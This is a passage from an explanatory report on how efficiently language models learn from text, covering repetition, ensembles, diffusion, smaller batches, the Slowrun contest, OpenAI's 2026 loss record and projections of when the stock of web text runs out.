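| 4 billion tokens, smaller batches and repeated passes | 35.8% |
| The same, averaging eight models | 40.6% |
| 73 billion tokens, original settings | 39.2% |

The 17.5-fold multiple comes from the ensemble beating a model trained on the full 73 billion tokens. But the baseline inflates this figure. Smaller batches alone raised the score with 4 billion tokens by almost 4 points, and the researchers did not try them with the full data set. A well-tuned model trained on all 73 billion tokens might have beaten the ensemble. The experiment is still useful evidence that these methods can improve a model already trained on a large amount of text.

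### Hiding words during training

Diffusion language models, which learn to restore hidden text, at first seemed to make much better use of repeated text than ordinary next-word models. *Diffusion Beats Autoregressive in Data-Constrained Settings* (2025), from Carnegie Mellon University, found that next-word models do better early in training. With further passes over the same text, the next-word models begin to overfit while diffusion models keep improving, so diffusion models perform better once compute passes a certain threshold.

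Ni, Liu and colleagues (2025) reported the same crossover in *Diffusion Language Models are Super Data Learners*. They trained a diffusion model with 1.7 billion parameters on 10 billion unique tokens of Python code. It overtook an ordinary model with matching settings after about 150 passes through the data, or 1.5 trillion tokens. Another diffusion model, trained on only a billion unique tokens of text, scored over 56% on HellaSwag, which asks for the most plausible ending to a short description, and over 33% on MMLU. Guessing would score 25% on either test.

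Much of diffusion's lead came from the weak regularisation of its opponent (regularisation is any technique that discourages overfitting, such as weight decay). Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining*, repeated the comparison with 100 million tokens, using both the usual weight decay and the much stronger kind. These are the losses for models with 257 million parameters:

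| Weight decay | Next-word model | Diffusion model |
|---|---|---|
| Usual (0.1) | 3.88 | 3.60 |
| Strong | 3.42 | 3.48 |

Strong weight decay helped both models and removed the diffusion model's lead. The next-word model's lower reported loss does not establish that it is better, because the diffusion model's reported loss is an upper bound on its true loss. Xu and colleagues found similar results at two other sizes.

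Ni and colleagues had found that adding random noise to ordinary models helped them but did not close the gap. The later comparison is more convincing because it used a weight decay known to suit scarce data. *What Makes Diffusion Language Models Super Data Learners?* (2025) reached a similar conclusion. It attributed most of the benefit to hiding tokens, and found that ordinary models could do as well or better with weight decay and dropout, which switches off random parts of a network during training.

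Hiding words is still worth a little on top of strong weight decay. Xu and colleagues trained next-word models on two versions of each passage, one intact and one with random words hidden:

total loss = loss on the intact passage + λ × loss on the passage with hidden words

The constant λ controls how much the second version counts. The method lowered loss at all five model sizes tested, by 0.006 for the smallest and about 0.03 for the two largest. This improvement is estimated to be equivalent to having 1.3 times as much unique text. The method also helped on computer code, although its settings were chosen using ordinary web text. The largest model improved on six of eight benchmark measures, including a gain of 10 points on BoolQ, a test of yes-or-no questions. GPT-BERT draws on the same principle.

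### Smaller batches

A batch is the set of passages a model processes between one update and the next. Developers like large batches because they can divide the work among many chips, but *Scaling Repeated-Data Pretraining* (Min, 2026) found that large batches are a poor choice for repeated text.

Min trained a model with 1.5 billion parameters on a billion unique tokens. Cutting the batch from 512 passages to 64 lowered the best loss from 3.124 to 2.977, and the model could make 20 useful passes through the text instead of 8. A small batch gives a noisier picture of the text, and this noise probably makes it harder for the model to memorise particular passages. Batches of 16 were worse than batches of 64, because the model made so many updates that it overfitted anyway.

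Joining the documents into new passages for each pass and changing how the model stores its representations of tokens lowered the loss further, to 2.946 after 32 passes. A model a tenth of the size kept improving for 240 passes. The rule of thumb about four passes therefore depends on how a developer trains the model. According to Min, changing the batch size alone changes how many times text can be repeated while remaining about as useful as new text.

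The multiple also depends on the single-pass model's batch size. Min's tuned training on a billion repeated tokens matched a single pass over six to eight times as much unique text when the single-pass model used batches of 64. With batches of 1,024, which are closer to common practice, the same result matched a single pass over about 16 times as much text, because the larger batches made the single-pass model worse.

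### The Slowrun contest

Researchers have combined many of these methods in Q Labs' *NanoGPT Slowrun*, a contest that began in February 2026. Entrants train a model on 100 million tokens of web text, or about 77 million words, which is within the range of what a child hears by age 12. The model with the lowest loss on unseen text wins. Some tracks limit training to 15 minutes, one hour or two hours on eight Nvidia H100 chips, while another has almost no limit.

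The contest's organisers later published a reference curve for measuring progress. Mandal, Berman and colleagues (2026), in *q0*, give the loss of a standard small language model, nanochat, trained on between 100 million and 2 billion tokens. Their own best result was a loss of 2.987. The reference model reached 3.0026 with 1.2 billion tokens and 2.9668 with 1.4 billion, so a loss of 2.987 lies about 44% of the way from the first point to the second:

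1.2 billion + 0.44 × 0.2 billion ≈ 1.29 billion tokens

1.29 billion ÷ 100 million ≈ 12.9

The table applies the same calculation to selected results without a tight time limit.

| Date in 2026 | Main change | Loss | Multiple |
|---|---|---|---|
| 26 February | One model with 2.7 billion parameters and strong weight decay | 3.402 | 3.9 |
| 27 February | Average of eight such models | 3.264 | 5.2 |
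| 7 March | Each new model also learns from the one before | 3.126 | 8.0 |
| 19 March | Larger models that run some layers several times | 3.045 | 10.1 |
| 23 April | More models and an extra task of predicting further ahead | 3.001 | 12.1 |
| June | Hundreds of saved versions from a few long runs | 2.987 | 12.9 |

The contest's first announcements reported multiples of 2.4 and then 5.5. Both are lower than this curve's values for the early entries, so the organisers have probably changed their reference since then. But the tenfold saving that Q Labs announced in March agrees with the curve.

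#### The June method

Mandal and colleagues built an ensemble with less computation by saving a copy of the model after every two passes through the training text, rather than training each member from scratch. The learning rate started high in each two-pass cycle, which pushed the model towards a new solution, and then fell so that the model could settle. After the first few cycles, they also trained the model to match the previous copy's predictions. They then used a small set of other text to decide how much weight to give each copy. The best combination included some copies that performed poorly alone but corrected mistakes the others made.

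This method needed about 56 passes to match eight separately trained models that had made 256 passes in total. The record loss of 2.987 took 960 passes, divided among five runs. Learning from the previous version was important, since without it the loss after 256 passes was 3.028 instead of 3.003.

#### Where the multiple comes from

Part of the 12.9-fold gain that Mandal and colleagues reported comes from comparison with a weak reference model. After a single pass over the 100 million tokens, their model had a loss of 3.802, which the reference model would need about 230 million tokens to match. A better model and settings therefore account for a multiple of 2.3 before any repetition. Four ordinary passes lowered the loss to 3.365 and raised the multiple to 4. The remaining factor of about 3.2 comes from the ensemble, the hundreds of further passes and the other refinements. That factor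 is close to the 3.75 that Kim and colleagues measured against a baseline that already repeated its text, although the headline figures of 12.9 and 5.17 are much further apart.

Entrants also made progress without much more compute. In the one-hour track, the best loss fell from 3.402 to 3.195 in two months, which raised the multiple from 3.9 to 6.1. They did this through many small changes, such as shuffling the text on every pass and averaging the parameters from different points in training. Some, such as the SwiGLU activation function, were already common in language models, so they would not help a developer who uses them.

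The largest savings in text required much more compute. The April record raised the multiple from 3.9 to 12.1, but it took 68 hours on 32 chips, about 350 times the chip time of the February baseline. That is roughly 27,000 times the compute of a single pass by the standard small model. Where more text is available, using it takes far less compute.

#### Loss and ability

On three benchmarks of simple science and common-sense questions, the multiple was even higher, at 16 for average accuracy, but this figure is noisy. On PIQA, a test of everyday physical reasoning, the 960-pass ensemble scored slightly lower than the 256-pass version despite its better loss, and the multiple fell from 17 to 14.7. Entrants also test their ideas on the same 10 million tokens of unseen text, so some of the improvement in loss may be specific to that sample.

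The results support the view that known methods can narrow the gap, and they fit the LessWrong essay's forecast that saving data will take more compute. The multiple of 12.9 is higher than the sevenfold to eightfold saving that the scaling law allows for an infinitely large model, although the baselines differ. It is still small compared with the gap for knowledge and reasoning. The record ensemble answered only 49% of the questions in ARC-Easy, a set of school science questions that usually have four options.

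### Text that a model writes for itself

A model can also turn its training text into new documents. In *Synthetic bootstrapped pretraining*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues at Apple and Stanford (2025) train a model on pairs of related documents from the original text, so that it learns to write the second when given the first. They then run it on the whole collection and train a new model on the original and generated documents together. Each generated document builds a new account around a central idea from its source, rather than only paraphrasing it.

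Ordinary pretraining teaches a model how words within a document relate to each other but makes little use of the connections between documents, which this method is meant to capture. The writer model learns only from the original text, so the improvement cannot come from a stronger teacher's data. The benefit of TinyDialogues could, because GPT-4 invented its conversations.

These experiments were far larger than Kim and colleagues' or Slowrun's, using 3 billion parameters and up to a trillion training tokens. The method beat ordinary repetition with the same compute. *Continually self-improving AI* (2026) reports that the method closed up to 60% of the gap between a model trained on repeated text and one trained on 20 times as much unique text.

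That does not make it equivalent to 12 times as much text, because the first additional text helps most. Suppose the 60% refers to loss and the corrected scaling law from Besiroglu and colleagues applies, with a data exponent of 0.366. If m is the multiple, then:

1 − m^−0.366 = 0.6 × (1 − 20^−0.366)

This gives a multiple of about 4. If repetition had already made the baseline's text four times as useful, the method would add a factor of only about 2.3. Either gain would still be useful at this scale, though 60% was the best result, not a typical one.

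### Training before the first word

Another approach is to train a model on artificial patterns before training it on text, in the hope of giving it a useful prior. One source is the cellular automaton, a grid of cells that change according to a fixed rule. In a 2026 experiment that Stern and colleagues describe, Lee and colleagues used small neural networks with random parameters as the rules. Each network repeatedly updated every cell based on its neighbours. The researchers discarded the simpler patterns and turned the rest into sequences of tokens. To predict the next token, a model has to infer the hidden rule, much as a reader has to work out what a passage is about.

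Lee and colleagues trained a model with 1.6 billion parameters on 164 million of these tokens and then on ordinary text. This lowered its perplexity by 5.7%. Perplexity is e raised to the power of the loss, so the loss fell by about 0.06.

Stern and colleagues found that the benefit depended on the model's starting values. They reproduced one of the experiments with a smaller model and about 9 billion tokens of text, and got a 5.4% improvement. They then changed only the size of the random numbers that initially represent each token. This lowered the perplexity of the model without artificial training by 9%, and the benefit of the automata disappeared.

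In further experiments, training on artificial patterns helped when the model had only 50 million or 100 million tokens of text, even with good starting values, but the advantage was gone by a billion tokens. This modestly supports the view that a good starting point helps a learner with as little language as a child gets. However, the artificial training used extra compute. When Stern and colleagues held total compute fixed, further passes over 100 million tokens of real text lowered loss more than any of the artificial data they tried.

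The models may have lost what they learned from the patterns, since their ability to predict the patterns began to decline as soon as ordinary text replaced them in training. Mixing the patterns into the text throughout training prevented this decline but did not clearly improve the models' language. Evolution may have produced a longer-lasting prior in humans, but none of the priors tested in these experiments greatly reduced the amount of text needed for training.

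### From millions of tokens to trillions

Many of these methods do the same job of preventing overfitting, so multiplying their savings would overstate the total. Diffusion lost its lead once weight decay was strong, and weight decay needed less tuning in Min's experiments once the batches were small. Some gains do combine, as when ensembles raised Kim and colleagues' limit from 2.29 times as much text for a single large model to 5.17 times. The extra training on hidden words multiplies the gain from strong weight decay by 1.3, but nobody has shown that it helps a large ensemble as much. Slowrun is a better guide to the combined savings, because its entrants keep only changes that still help after all the earlier ones.

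It is less certain that the savings would hold at the scale of leading models. Kim and colleagues' curves for different recipes had nearly the same shape from 200 million to 1.6 billion tokens, which implies that the multiple stays constant as the amount of text grows. But Llama 3.1's training set is about 10,000 times larger than the largest in that range. Xu and colleagues also found that a shortage of text hurts large models more than small ones, which the additive scaling law does not allow for.

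Compute would be a serious obstacle. Kim and colleagues' best single model had seven parameters for every token of text. At that ratio, a model trained on Llama 3.1's text would need about 110 trillion parameters, roughly as many as the brain has synapses. Training it on that text eight times would take more than 2,000 times the compute that Meta used, and would reduce the text needed by about half. A smaller model would take less compute but would probably save less text.

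Min calculated what repetition might involve for a more ordinary model. In experiments with up to 3 billion unique tokens, the number of useful passes fell as models grew and rose with the amount of text:

useful passes ≈ 37.6 × (parameters in billions)^−0.70 × (unique tokens in billions)^0.51

For a model with 70 billion parameters and 10 trillion unique tokens, this comes to about 214 passes. The total compute would be only about 24 times Llama 3.1's, but the small batches would require 340 million sequential updates. On 6,144 H100 chips, training would take 22.6 years. Min estimates that dividing each update among eight times as many chips would make it 3.75 times faster, reducing training to about six years. Larger batches would shorten training further but raise the final loss. Min treats these numbers as an illustration because they extend the results to more than 3,000 times as much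 text as any of the experiments used.

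## Whether frontier models have become more data-efficient

Small experiments show that developers can reduce the amount of text a model needs, but not whether the developers of leading models have done so. These developers rarely disclose how much text they use, so outsiders rely on estimates of "algorithmic progress", most of which measure savings in compute, and on a record of pretraining loss that OpenAI published in November 2026.

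### Saving compute without saving text

Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* defines software progress as a reduction in the training compute needed for the same capability, through better algorithms or better data. It calls the usual name, algorithmic progress, a bit of a misnomer. An invented example shows why this measure leaves the question of text open. Three developers reach the same loss:

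| Developer | Parameters used for each token | Tokens of text | Compute (6 × parameters × tokens) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original method | 10 billion | 200 billion | 1.2 × 10²² FLOPs |
| Cheaper network | 5 billion | 200 billion | 6 × 10²¹ FLOPs |
| Better learner | 10 billion | 100 billion | 6 × 10²¹ FLOPs |

Both newer methods halve the compute, but the one whose network uses less compute per token has a data-efficiency multiple of 1, while the one that needs less data has a multiple of 2.

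Mixture-of-experts models use less compute per token because each token passes through only part of the network. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* guesses that they cut compute about threefold. It also cites research in which five other changes, including SwiGLU and better tokenizers, together reduced compute by less than 1.5-fold.

Some savings in compute even require more text. *Measuring the dark energy of AI progress* estimates that a 2024 replication of OpenAI's GPT-2 took about a third of the original's FLOPs. It attributes the saving to better data and to avoiding GPT-2's many passes over the same text. Replacing repeated text with new text saves compute but uses more unique tokens.

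### The threefold estimate

*Algorithmic progress in language models* provides the best-known estimate of the pace of progress. It uses published results for 231 models from 2012 to 2023, tested on Wikipedia articles and on the Penn Treebank, an older collection of English text. It estimates that the compute needed to reach a given loss halved about every 8.4 months, a 2.7-fold improvement a year (95% confidence interval roughly 1.8 to 6.3).

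The researchers also tried to separate savings in text from savings in model size. They took the scaling law and replaced the real number of tokens, D, with an "effective" number that grows each year as methods improve:

effective D = D × e^(g × years)

Here g is the yearly rate of improvement. Parameters have a separate rate, modeled the same way. The central estimates imply that effective data doubled about every nine months, while effective parameters took almost 12 years to double. Taken at face value, these estimates mean that nearly all the progress was in data efficiency.

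However, neither the rate for data nor the rate for parameters was statistically significant. When the researchers refitted the formula to random resamples of the models, a higher rate for data came with a lower rate for parameters, so only the combined rate was reliable. They also could not tell whether newer models used text better or were trained on better text, because either would let a newer model reach the same loss with fewer tokens. The threefold figure is therefore a historical estimate of compute efficiency and is weak evidence about data efficiency.

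### Better recipes or better data

An experiment can separate the effects of methods and data by applying old methods to new data and new methods to old data. Patel and Han (2026) did this for 2019 to 2025 in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*. For each year, they took a public data set and a published training recipe, which covers the network's design and training settings. The recipes ranged from GPT-2's in 2019 to that of OLMo 2, an open model, at the end of the period. Patel and Han then trained models with different combinations of recipe and data set, using up to 10¹⁹ FLOPs.

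Loss would not have been a fair way to compare the models, since a model does better on text that resembles its training data. The comparison instead used OLMES, a set of ten fairly easy, mostly multiple-choice benchmarks. At 10¹⁹ FLOPs, improvements in data reduced the compute needed 12-fold, and improvements in recipes reduced it 3.7-fold.

Patel and Han put the overall gain at 1.57-fold a year. This rate comes from comparing the 2019 recipe on 2019 data directly with the 2025 recipe on 2025 data:

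1.57⁶ ≈ 15

Multiplying the separate gains gives a much larger total, 12 × 3.7 ≈ 44, or 1.88-fold a year. Patel and Han report that the two kinds of improvement were mostly independent, since adding their effects explained 88% of the variation in scores. If they were fully independent and scores rose steadily with each doubling of compute, the joint gain should have been close to 44. The measured joint gain was smaller, which suggests that the gains partly overlap or that the measurements are noisy. For the two together, 1.57-fold a year is the safer estimate.

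This estimate is lower than the earlier one partly because it covers a different period. The earlier study begins in 2012, before the invention of the transformer, to which it attributes about a sevenfold saving. The newer estimate excludes that saving because it starts from GPT-2, which was already a transformer.

#### From compute to text

Patel and Han measured compute, so their figures need converting before they bear on data efficiency. If the newer recipes saved only parameters, the saving in text was zero. If they saved only text, it was the full 3.7-fold. If model size and text shrank by the same factor, it was the square root:

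√3.7 ≈ 1.9

That would be an improvement of about 12% a year in how well models learn from a given text. Under the same assumption, better data would reduce the number of tokens needed by a factor of 3.5.

Better data does not necessarily reduce the demand for raw text, though. The 2019 data set OpenWebText contains about 9 billion tokens from pages that Reddit users had recommended. Ultra-FineWeb, a 2025 data set, comes from far broader scrapes of the web, and its developers trained a classifier to pick out the text most likely to improve a model. If such a filter keeps one page in ten and a model then needs 3.5 times fewer tokens, the developer still has to start with almost three times as much raw text as before.

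#### The problem of scale

The largest training runs in the experiment used 10¹⁹ FLOPs, about a four-millionth of Llama 3.1's compute. At Chinchilla's ratio of 20 tokens per parameter, that is enough to train a 290-million-parameter model on about 6 billion tokens. Even the 2019 data set had more tokens than that.

Patel and Han think data quality may matter less for leading models. A small model has little capacity to spare for useless text, while a large one can absorb a great deal of it and still learn from the good parts. Developers also train leading models at up to 100 times Chinchilla's ratio of text to model size. A strict filter would leave too little text for this, so developers would have to repeat it dozens of times during training.

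The experiment may also understate how much recipes matter. According to Patel and Han, much research on model design made it possible to train very large models by preventing failures or saving memory. Small training runs benefit little from this work. Patel and Han also did not test synthetic data, which leading developers use widely.

The public recipes also come from a period when developers had plenty of text, so they leave out most of the methods that did well in contests such as Slowrun. The experiment is good evidence that, up to 2025, better data improved small open models more than better recipes did. It can't show what happened inside the leading companies or in 2026.

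### OpenAI's loss record

In *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026), Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, published the first long record of base-model loss from a leading company. Base models have finished pretraining but not the later stages of training. OpenAI measured all its models on the same sample of its own code, which it had kept out of training. Pachocki's main purpose was to propose loss as a shared measure for safety standards, not to settle how much text models need.

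METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, fitted two straight lines to the pretraining loss results, leaving out OpenAI's newest internal model. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) reports that loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 and by about 0.156 a year after a break in February 2026. The second rate is 7.1 times the first, so six months of progress at that rate equals about three and a half years at the earlier pace.

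The scaling law predicts the opposite pattern under steady growth. If a developer doubles both model size and text every year, the law's size and data terms each shrink by a little over a fifth annually, so loss falls by less each time. Unless the break comes from how OpenAI measured loss, the company must have increased its resources much faster than before or changed something else.

#### Whether the break is real

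Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, notes that the losses of GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 differ little, although almost three years separate the models. The large fall came between GPT-5.2 and GPT-6.2. He also notes that the losses may not be directly comparable, because OpenAI changed its tokenizer, the software that splits text into tokens, between GPT-4 and GPT-4o. If the new tokenizer divides the same code into 10% fewer tokens, an equally good model has an 11% higher loss per token. Without a correction, this would hide some of the progress before 2026 and make the break in the trend look sharper.

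The sample of code is also small, as OpenAI acknowledges, and the philosopher Toby Ord has suggested that the shape of the graph could be an artefact. One concern is that developers now put more emphasis on code, which would lower the loss on code even if the models learned no better. In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, Ivanov measured 19 open models on code, web text and a mixture of other material, correcting for different tokenizers. The three measures were strongly correlated, and Ivanov concludes that the use of code matters little. This makes Ord's concern less pressing, but OpenAI's models may differ from open ones. A second test on ordinary prose would be more convincing.

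#### Many routes to the same loss

Even if the break is real, loss alone cannot show how efficiently a model learned. Each change in the table lowers Chinchilla's loss by the same 0.02 under the corrected scaling law from Besiroglu and colleagues.

| Change | Parameters | Tokens | Compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| More text | 70 billion | 3.3 trillion | 2.3 times as much |
| Larger model | 160 billion | 1.4 trillion | 2.3 times as much |
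| Better learning method | 70 billion | 1.4 trillion | The same, or more if the method needs it |
| More useful text | 70 billion | 1.4 trillion | The same |

The larger model saves text by using more compute. The original would need 3.3 trillion tokens to match it. Even someone who knew the model's size and token count could not tell the last two rows apart. OpenAI published neither figure, and it probably changed several of these things at once.

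The flat years are just as hard to interpret. If GPT-5.2 was much smaller than GPT-4 or trained on less text, a similar loss could still reflect a large gain in efficiency. Mowshowitz notes that GPT-4.5, an unusually large model, had about the same loss as the later GPT-5.5. OpenAI may have learned to do more with a smaller model, or it may have used more or better text.

In *gw's Shortform*, the LessWrong user gw (2026) argues that METR should have considered a more ordinary explanation for the break. On this account, OpenAI spent two years failing to scale up pretraining. Around March 2026 it fixed the problem, applied two years of accumulated research to a single model, and then quickly began using computing capacity it could not use before. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, had described that model, code-named Spud, as the result of two years of research. gw does not claim to know that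 this explanation is right, only that any other should have to be more convincing.

This account fits the timing well, and it would mean that a sevenfold acceleration was partly catching up. Data efficiency could also have improved, because the accumulated research could have included ways to learn more from each token. In 2025, OpenAI's staff expected more research of that kind.

Anthropic responded on 4 December by publishing its own loss curve in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). Like OpenAI's, the curve falls over time and plots loss against dates rather than the amount of text.

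#### Ability as a substitute for loss

Models have become much more capable, but this is weak evidence about pretraining. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) compares OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3, which had roughly the same pretraining loss but scored 127 and 149 on a capabilities index. Much of the difference came from reinforcement learning. Ivanov found that open models with the same loss still gained 6.9 points a year on the Epoch Capabilities Index, about half the best open models' annual gain of 13.3 points.

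The two kinds of measure also give different results for 2026. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) describes a METR research note of 5 December on why loss for OpenAI's models broke its trend while two capability indices did not. METR hypothesizes that models differ in how much they gain from producing more output tokens. If so, loss can change without an equal change in an index. For now, the indices do not confirm the sevenfold acceleration.

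### How strong the case is

Frontier models have probably become somewhat more data-efficient. Public recipes improved between 2019 and 2025, and it would be surprising if none of that gain came from learning more per token. Frontier developers have a strong reason to look for methods that learn more per token, and small experiments show that such methods exist. OpenAI's loss also fell too fast during 2026 to attribute the drop to growth in human-written text, since the web grows by only about 3% a year.

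The size of the improvement is much less certain. The public evidence supports the view that better recipes roughly halved the data needed over six years, and even that estimate depends on how one divides the gain between parameters and text. OpenAI's record is compatible with a much larger gain in 2026, but larger models, more computing power and better data could also explain that record. The evidence up to 2025 favours Patel's claim that models improved mainly because of their data, while the evidence for 2026 does not clearly favour any of the three views of the gap.

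### What a laboratory would have to publish

Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, asks for OpenAI's chart with training FLOPs in place of dates. That would help to separate better methods from greater scale, but it would still measure compute efficiency. To judge data efficiency, outsiders would need these facts about each base model:

- the number of unique tokens and how many times the model went over them
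- how much of the text other models wrote, and what those models had learned from
- the number of parameters and the training compute
- the loss on several kinds of text, measured per character so that the tokenizer does not matter

These facts would still not separate better learning from better text. A company could do that by repeating Patel and Han's experiment at a larger scale, with the amount of text as the measure. It would train models with its 2023 and 2026 recipes on the same text, in several amounts, using the best model size and number of passes for each. That would give a data-efficiency multiple for the recipe alone. Running both recipes again with equal compute would show how much of the saving in text came from extra compute.

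Such an experiment need not be as large as a leading model's training run. Each run of 10²³ FLOPs would use less than 1% of Llama 3.1's compute and still be 10,000 times larger than Patel and Han's. Pachocki says OpenAI hesitated to publish its models' losses because they show competitors more clearly where it stands. A company with the same worry could publish only the multiples and the scale of the experiments, and keep its recipes and the size of its training set secret.

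## Whether efficiency gains can outrun the supply of text

Data efficiency can prevent a shortage of text only if it improves fast enough. The amount of text on the web grows slowly, while developers have more than doubled the size of their training sets each year. How long the supply lasts depends on its size, how fast developers' use of it grows, and how quickly data efficiency improves.

### The stock of text

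The usual estimate of the stock of text is about 300 trillion tokens, from *Will we run out of data?* (Villalobos, Ho and colleagues, 2024). Epoch AI, where the study was done, gives a 90% confidence interval of 100 trillion to 1,000 trillion.

The researchers began by estimating the number of pages in Google's index. They searched for 100 words and compared the number of results for each with how common the word is in a large sample of web text. If a word appears on one page in a thousand and Google reports 250 million results, the index holds about 250 billion pages. From there, the calculation is roughly:

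250 billion pages × 7,000 bytes of text per page ÷ 4 bytes per token ≈ 440 trillion tokens

Villalobos and colleagues put the total at 510 trillion tokens, probably because they used a range of values for each input. They then assumed, based on filtering experiments, that only 10% to 40% of web text is good enough to train on once duplicates are removed. They also multiplied the remaining text by up to five, because models can learn from repeated passes over the same text. For example, keeping 20% of the text leaves about 100 trillion tokens, and multiplying by three gives about 300 trillion.

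The 300 trillion tokens are therefore not all unique. The estimate already includes the benefit of repeating text, so adding that benefit again would count it twice.

In 2022, Epoch AI estimated that there were about 10 trillion tokens of high-quality text and expected developers to use them up by 2024. It raised the estimate thirtyfold after other researchers found that carefully filtered web pages can be as useful as books and scientific papers, and that training on the same text repeatedly does little harm. Meta trained Llama 3.1 on more than 10 trillion tokens in 2024, so the first forecast was too pessimistic.

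The 2024 forecast gives an 80% chance that a single training run will use the whole stock of text between 2026 and 2032, with 2028 as the median. The date depends on how developers divide their compute between model size and training text, since many train small models on more text than the scaling law recommends. Epoch AI estimated that the text would last until 2027 if developers used five times the recommended ratio of text to parameters, and only until 2025 if they used a hundred times. Published training sets suggest that the 2025 case did not happen.

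In *AI in 2030*, a 2025 report commissioned by Google DeepMind, Epoch AI kept the range of 100 trillion to 1,000 trillion tokens for the supply of public human-written text. It still expected that developers could use all of this text before 2030, but thought other kinds of data would let training continue to grow.

### How fast developers use it

Estimates of the growth in training data vary with the models they include. Villalobos and colleagues found that training data grew 2.4-fold a year among about 80 language models from 2010 to 2024. *AI in 2030* gives 2.7-fold, and Epoch AI gives 3.7-fold on a page that tracks the size of training sets. From GPT-3 in 2020 to Qwen3 in 2025, training data grew about 2.6-fold a year.

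Growth in compute implies a slightly lower growth rate for text use. Epoch AI estimates that the compute used to train leading models has risen about fivefold a year since 2020. If the amount of training text rises with the square root of compute, it grows by a factor of √5, or about 2.2, each year.

The largest training sets in Epoch AI's table, which runs to August 2025, are mostly around 30 trillion tokens, the amount Meta used for its Llama 4 models. One entry, for OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, is far larger at 150 trillion. OpenAI has not published that number. Epoch AI probably inferred it from the model's compute, since dividing the listed compute by six times the roughly 5 billion parameters the model uses for each token gives about 160 trillion. If so, the figure includes any repeated text, and the number of unique tokens could be much lower.

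Growth may also have slowed for a time. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* reported in 2025 that developers had paused the rapid scaling of pretraining, partly because they were short of chips and partly because they had found more efficient ways to turn compute into performance. One of these, reinforcement learning, needs little human text. *AI in 2030* cites an estimate that DeepSeek used tens of millions of human-written tokens to train its R1 model to reason, while the model itself generated trillions. But scaling may have sped up again in 2026, if OpenAI's falling loss came partly from larger training runs.

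### A model of the race

A simple formula shows how these quantities interact. Let D be the number of tokens a leading model uses now and S the stock. Suppose the amount of text developers would want with today's methods grows g-fold a year, while better methods reduce the text needed for a given result e-fold a year. After t years, a developer needs this much text:

D × (g/e)^t

The stock runs out when this equals S. Taking logarithms gives:

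t = ln(S/D) ÷ ln(g/e)

The table uses illustrative values of S = 300 trillion and D = 30 trillion. Each cell gives the number of years until one training run uses the whole stock.

| Growth in demand (g) | No efficiency gain (e = 1) | e = 1.12 | e = 1.5 | e = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 5.7 | 7.9 | Never | Never |
| 2 | 3.3 | 4.0 | 8.0 | Never |
| 2.4 | 2.6 | 3.0 | 4.9 | 12.6 |
| 2.7 | 2.3 | 2.6 | 3.9 | 7.7 |
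| 3.7 | 1.8 | 1.9 | 2.6 | 3.7 |

The text never runs out if efficiency improves at least as fast as demand grows. The column for e = 1.12 uses the yearly improvement suggested by Patel and Han's experiments with public training recipes. At that rate, better methods delay exhaustion by less than a year unless demand grows unusually slowly. If demand doubles and efficiency rises by 50% each year, better methods delay exhaustion by almost five years.

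The size of the stock matters less than the wide range of estimates suggests. With g = 2 and no efficiency gain, 100 trillion tokens would last 1.7 years and 1,000 trillion would last 5.1, so a tenfold difference in the stock changes how long the text lasts by only 3.3 years. Growth in the web matters even less. Villalobos and colleagues considered growth rates of up to 10% a year, and at that rate a stock of 300 trillion tokens would last 3.9 years instead of 3.3.

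The 30-trillion-token starting point dates from about April 2025, so 3.3 years ends in mid-2028. That agrees with Epoch AI's median, although the two calculations share most of their data. If a leading model had already used 150 trillion unique tokens, only one doubling would remain.

The formula also assumes that developers use every efficiency gain to save text, but they might prefer a better model. If a new method made each token as useful as ten, the corrected scaling law implies that a developer with fixed compute would get the lowest loss by training a larger model on about 3.3 times less text, not ten times less. If developers did this with g = 2 and e = 1.5, the stock would last 4.7 years instead of eight, and efficiency would have to improve almost fourfold a year to stop their use of text from growing. They would have more reason to save text once it became scarce.

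### Single gains and continuing gains

A new method may reduce the text needed once, without leading to further reductions. A single k-fold gain has the same effect as a stock k times as large, so it adds this many years:

extra years = ln k ÷ ln(g/e)

The next table assumes no other improvement in efficiency.

| Single gain | Extra years if g = 2 | Extra years if g = 2.7 |
|---|---|---|
| 3.75-fold (the best ensemble that Kim and colleagues trained) | 1.9 | 1.3 |
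| 10-fold | 3.3 | 2.3 |
| 1,000-fold | 10.0 | 7.0 |
| 100,000-fold (near human level) | 16.6 | 11.6 |

Adding Kim and colleagues' 3.75-fold gain does not count the benefit of repetition twice, because their baseline already repeated its text. Adding Mandal and colleagues' 12.9-fold gain would count it twice. Both gains may shrink with trillions of tokens.

Using more compute on the same text probably gives a one-time gain in data efficiency. Qin and colleagues found that the number of useful tokens gained this way levels off at a point that depends on model size and the amount of text. Slowrun showed a similar pattern, with rapid gains in its first two months and little improvement after that.

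A series of separate discoveries could still have the same effect as steady improvement. A tenfold gain every 3.3 years, for example, is equivalent to doubling efficiency every year (e = 2). But at that rate models would become 100,000 times as efficient in about 17 years. Continuing beyond that would require them to learn from less text than people need, and nobody knows whether that is possible.

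Demand for text would probably stop growing sooner than that. If text use rises with the square root of compute, using 100,000 times as much text takes 10 billion times as much compute. Villalobos and colleagues expect limits on chips, electricity and money to slow the growth of training well before then, and growth in their compute-based projection slows after about 2030. A learner close to human efficiency would therefore end the shortage of general text in practice, even though the formula gives it only 17 years. A tenfold gain in efficiency would not end the shortage, because developers could use it up with a hundredfold increase in compute, and *AI in 2030* projects a thousandfold increase by 2030.

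### After the text runs out

Progress would not stop as soon as the whole stock had been used, because developers could keep training larger models on the same text. Epoch AI estimates that this could help as much as a further hundredfold increase in compute with the usual balance of model size and text, after which the benefit would level off. In Patel's argument, larger models can reduce the text needed by at most a factor of seven to eight, which corresponds to a 50-fold to 70-fold increase in compute, close to Epoch AI's estimate.

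#### Text written by models

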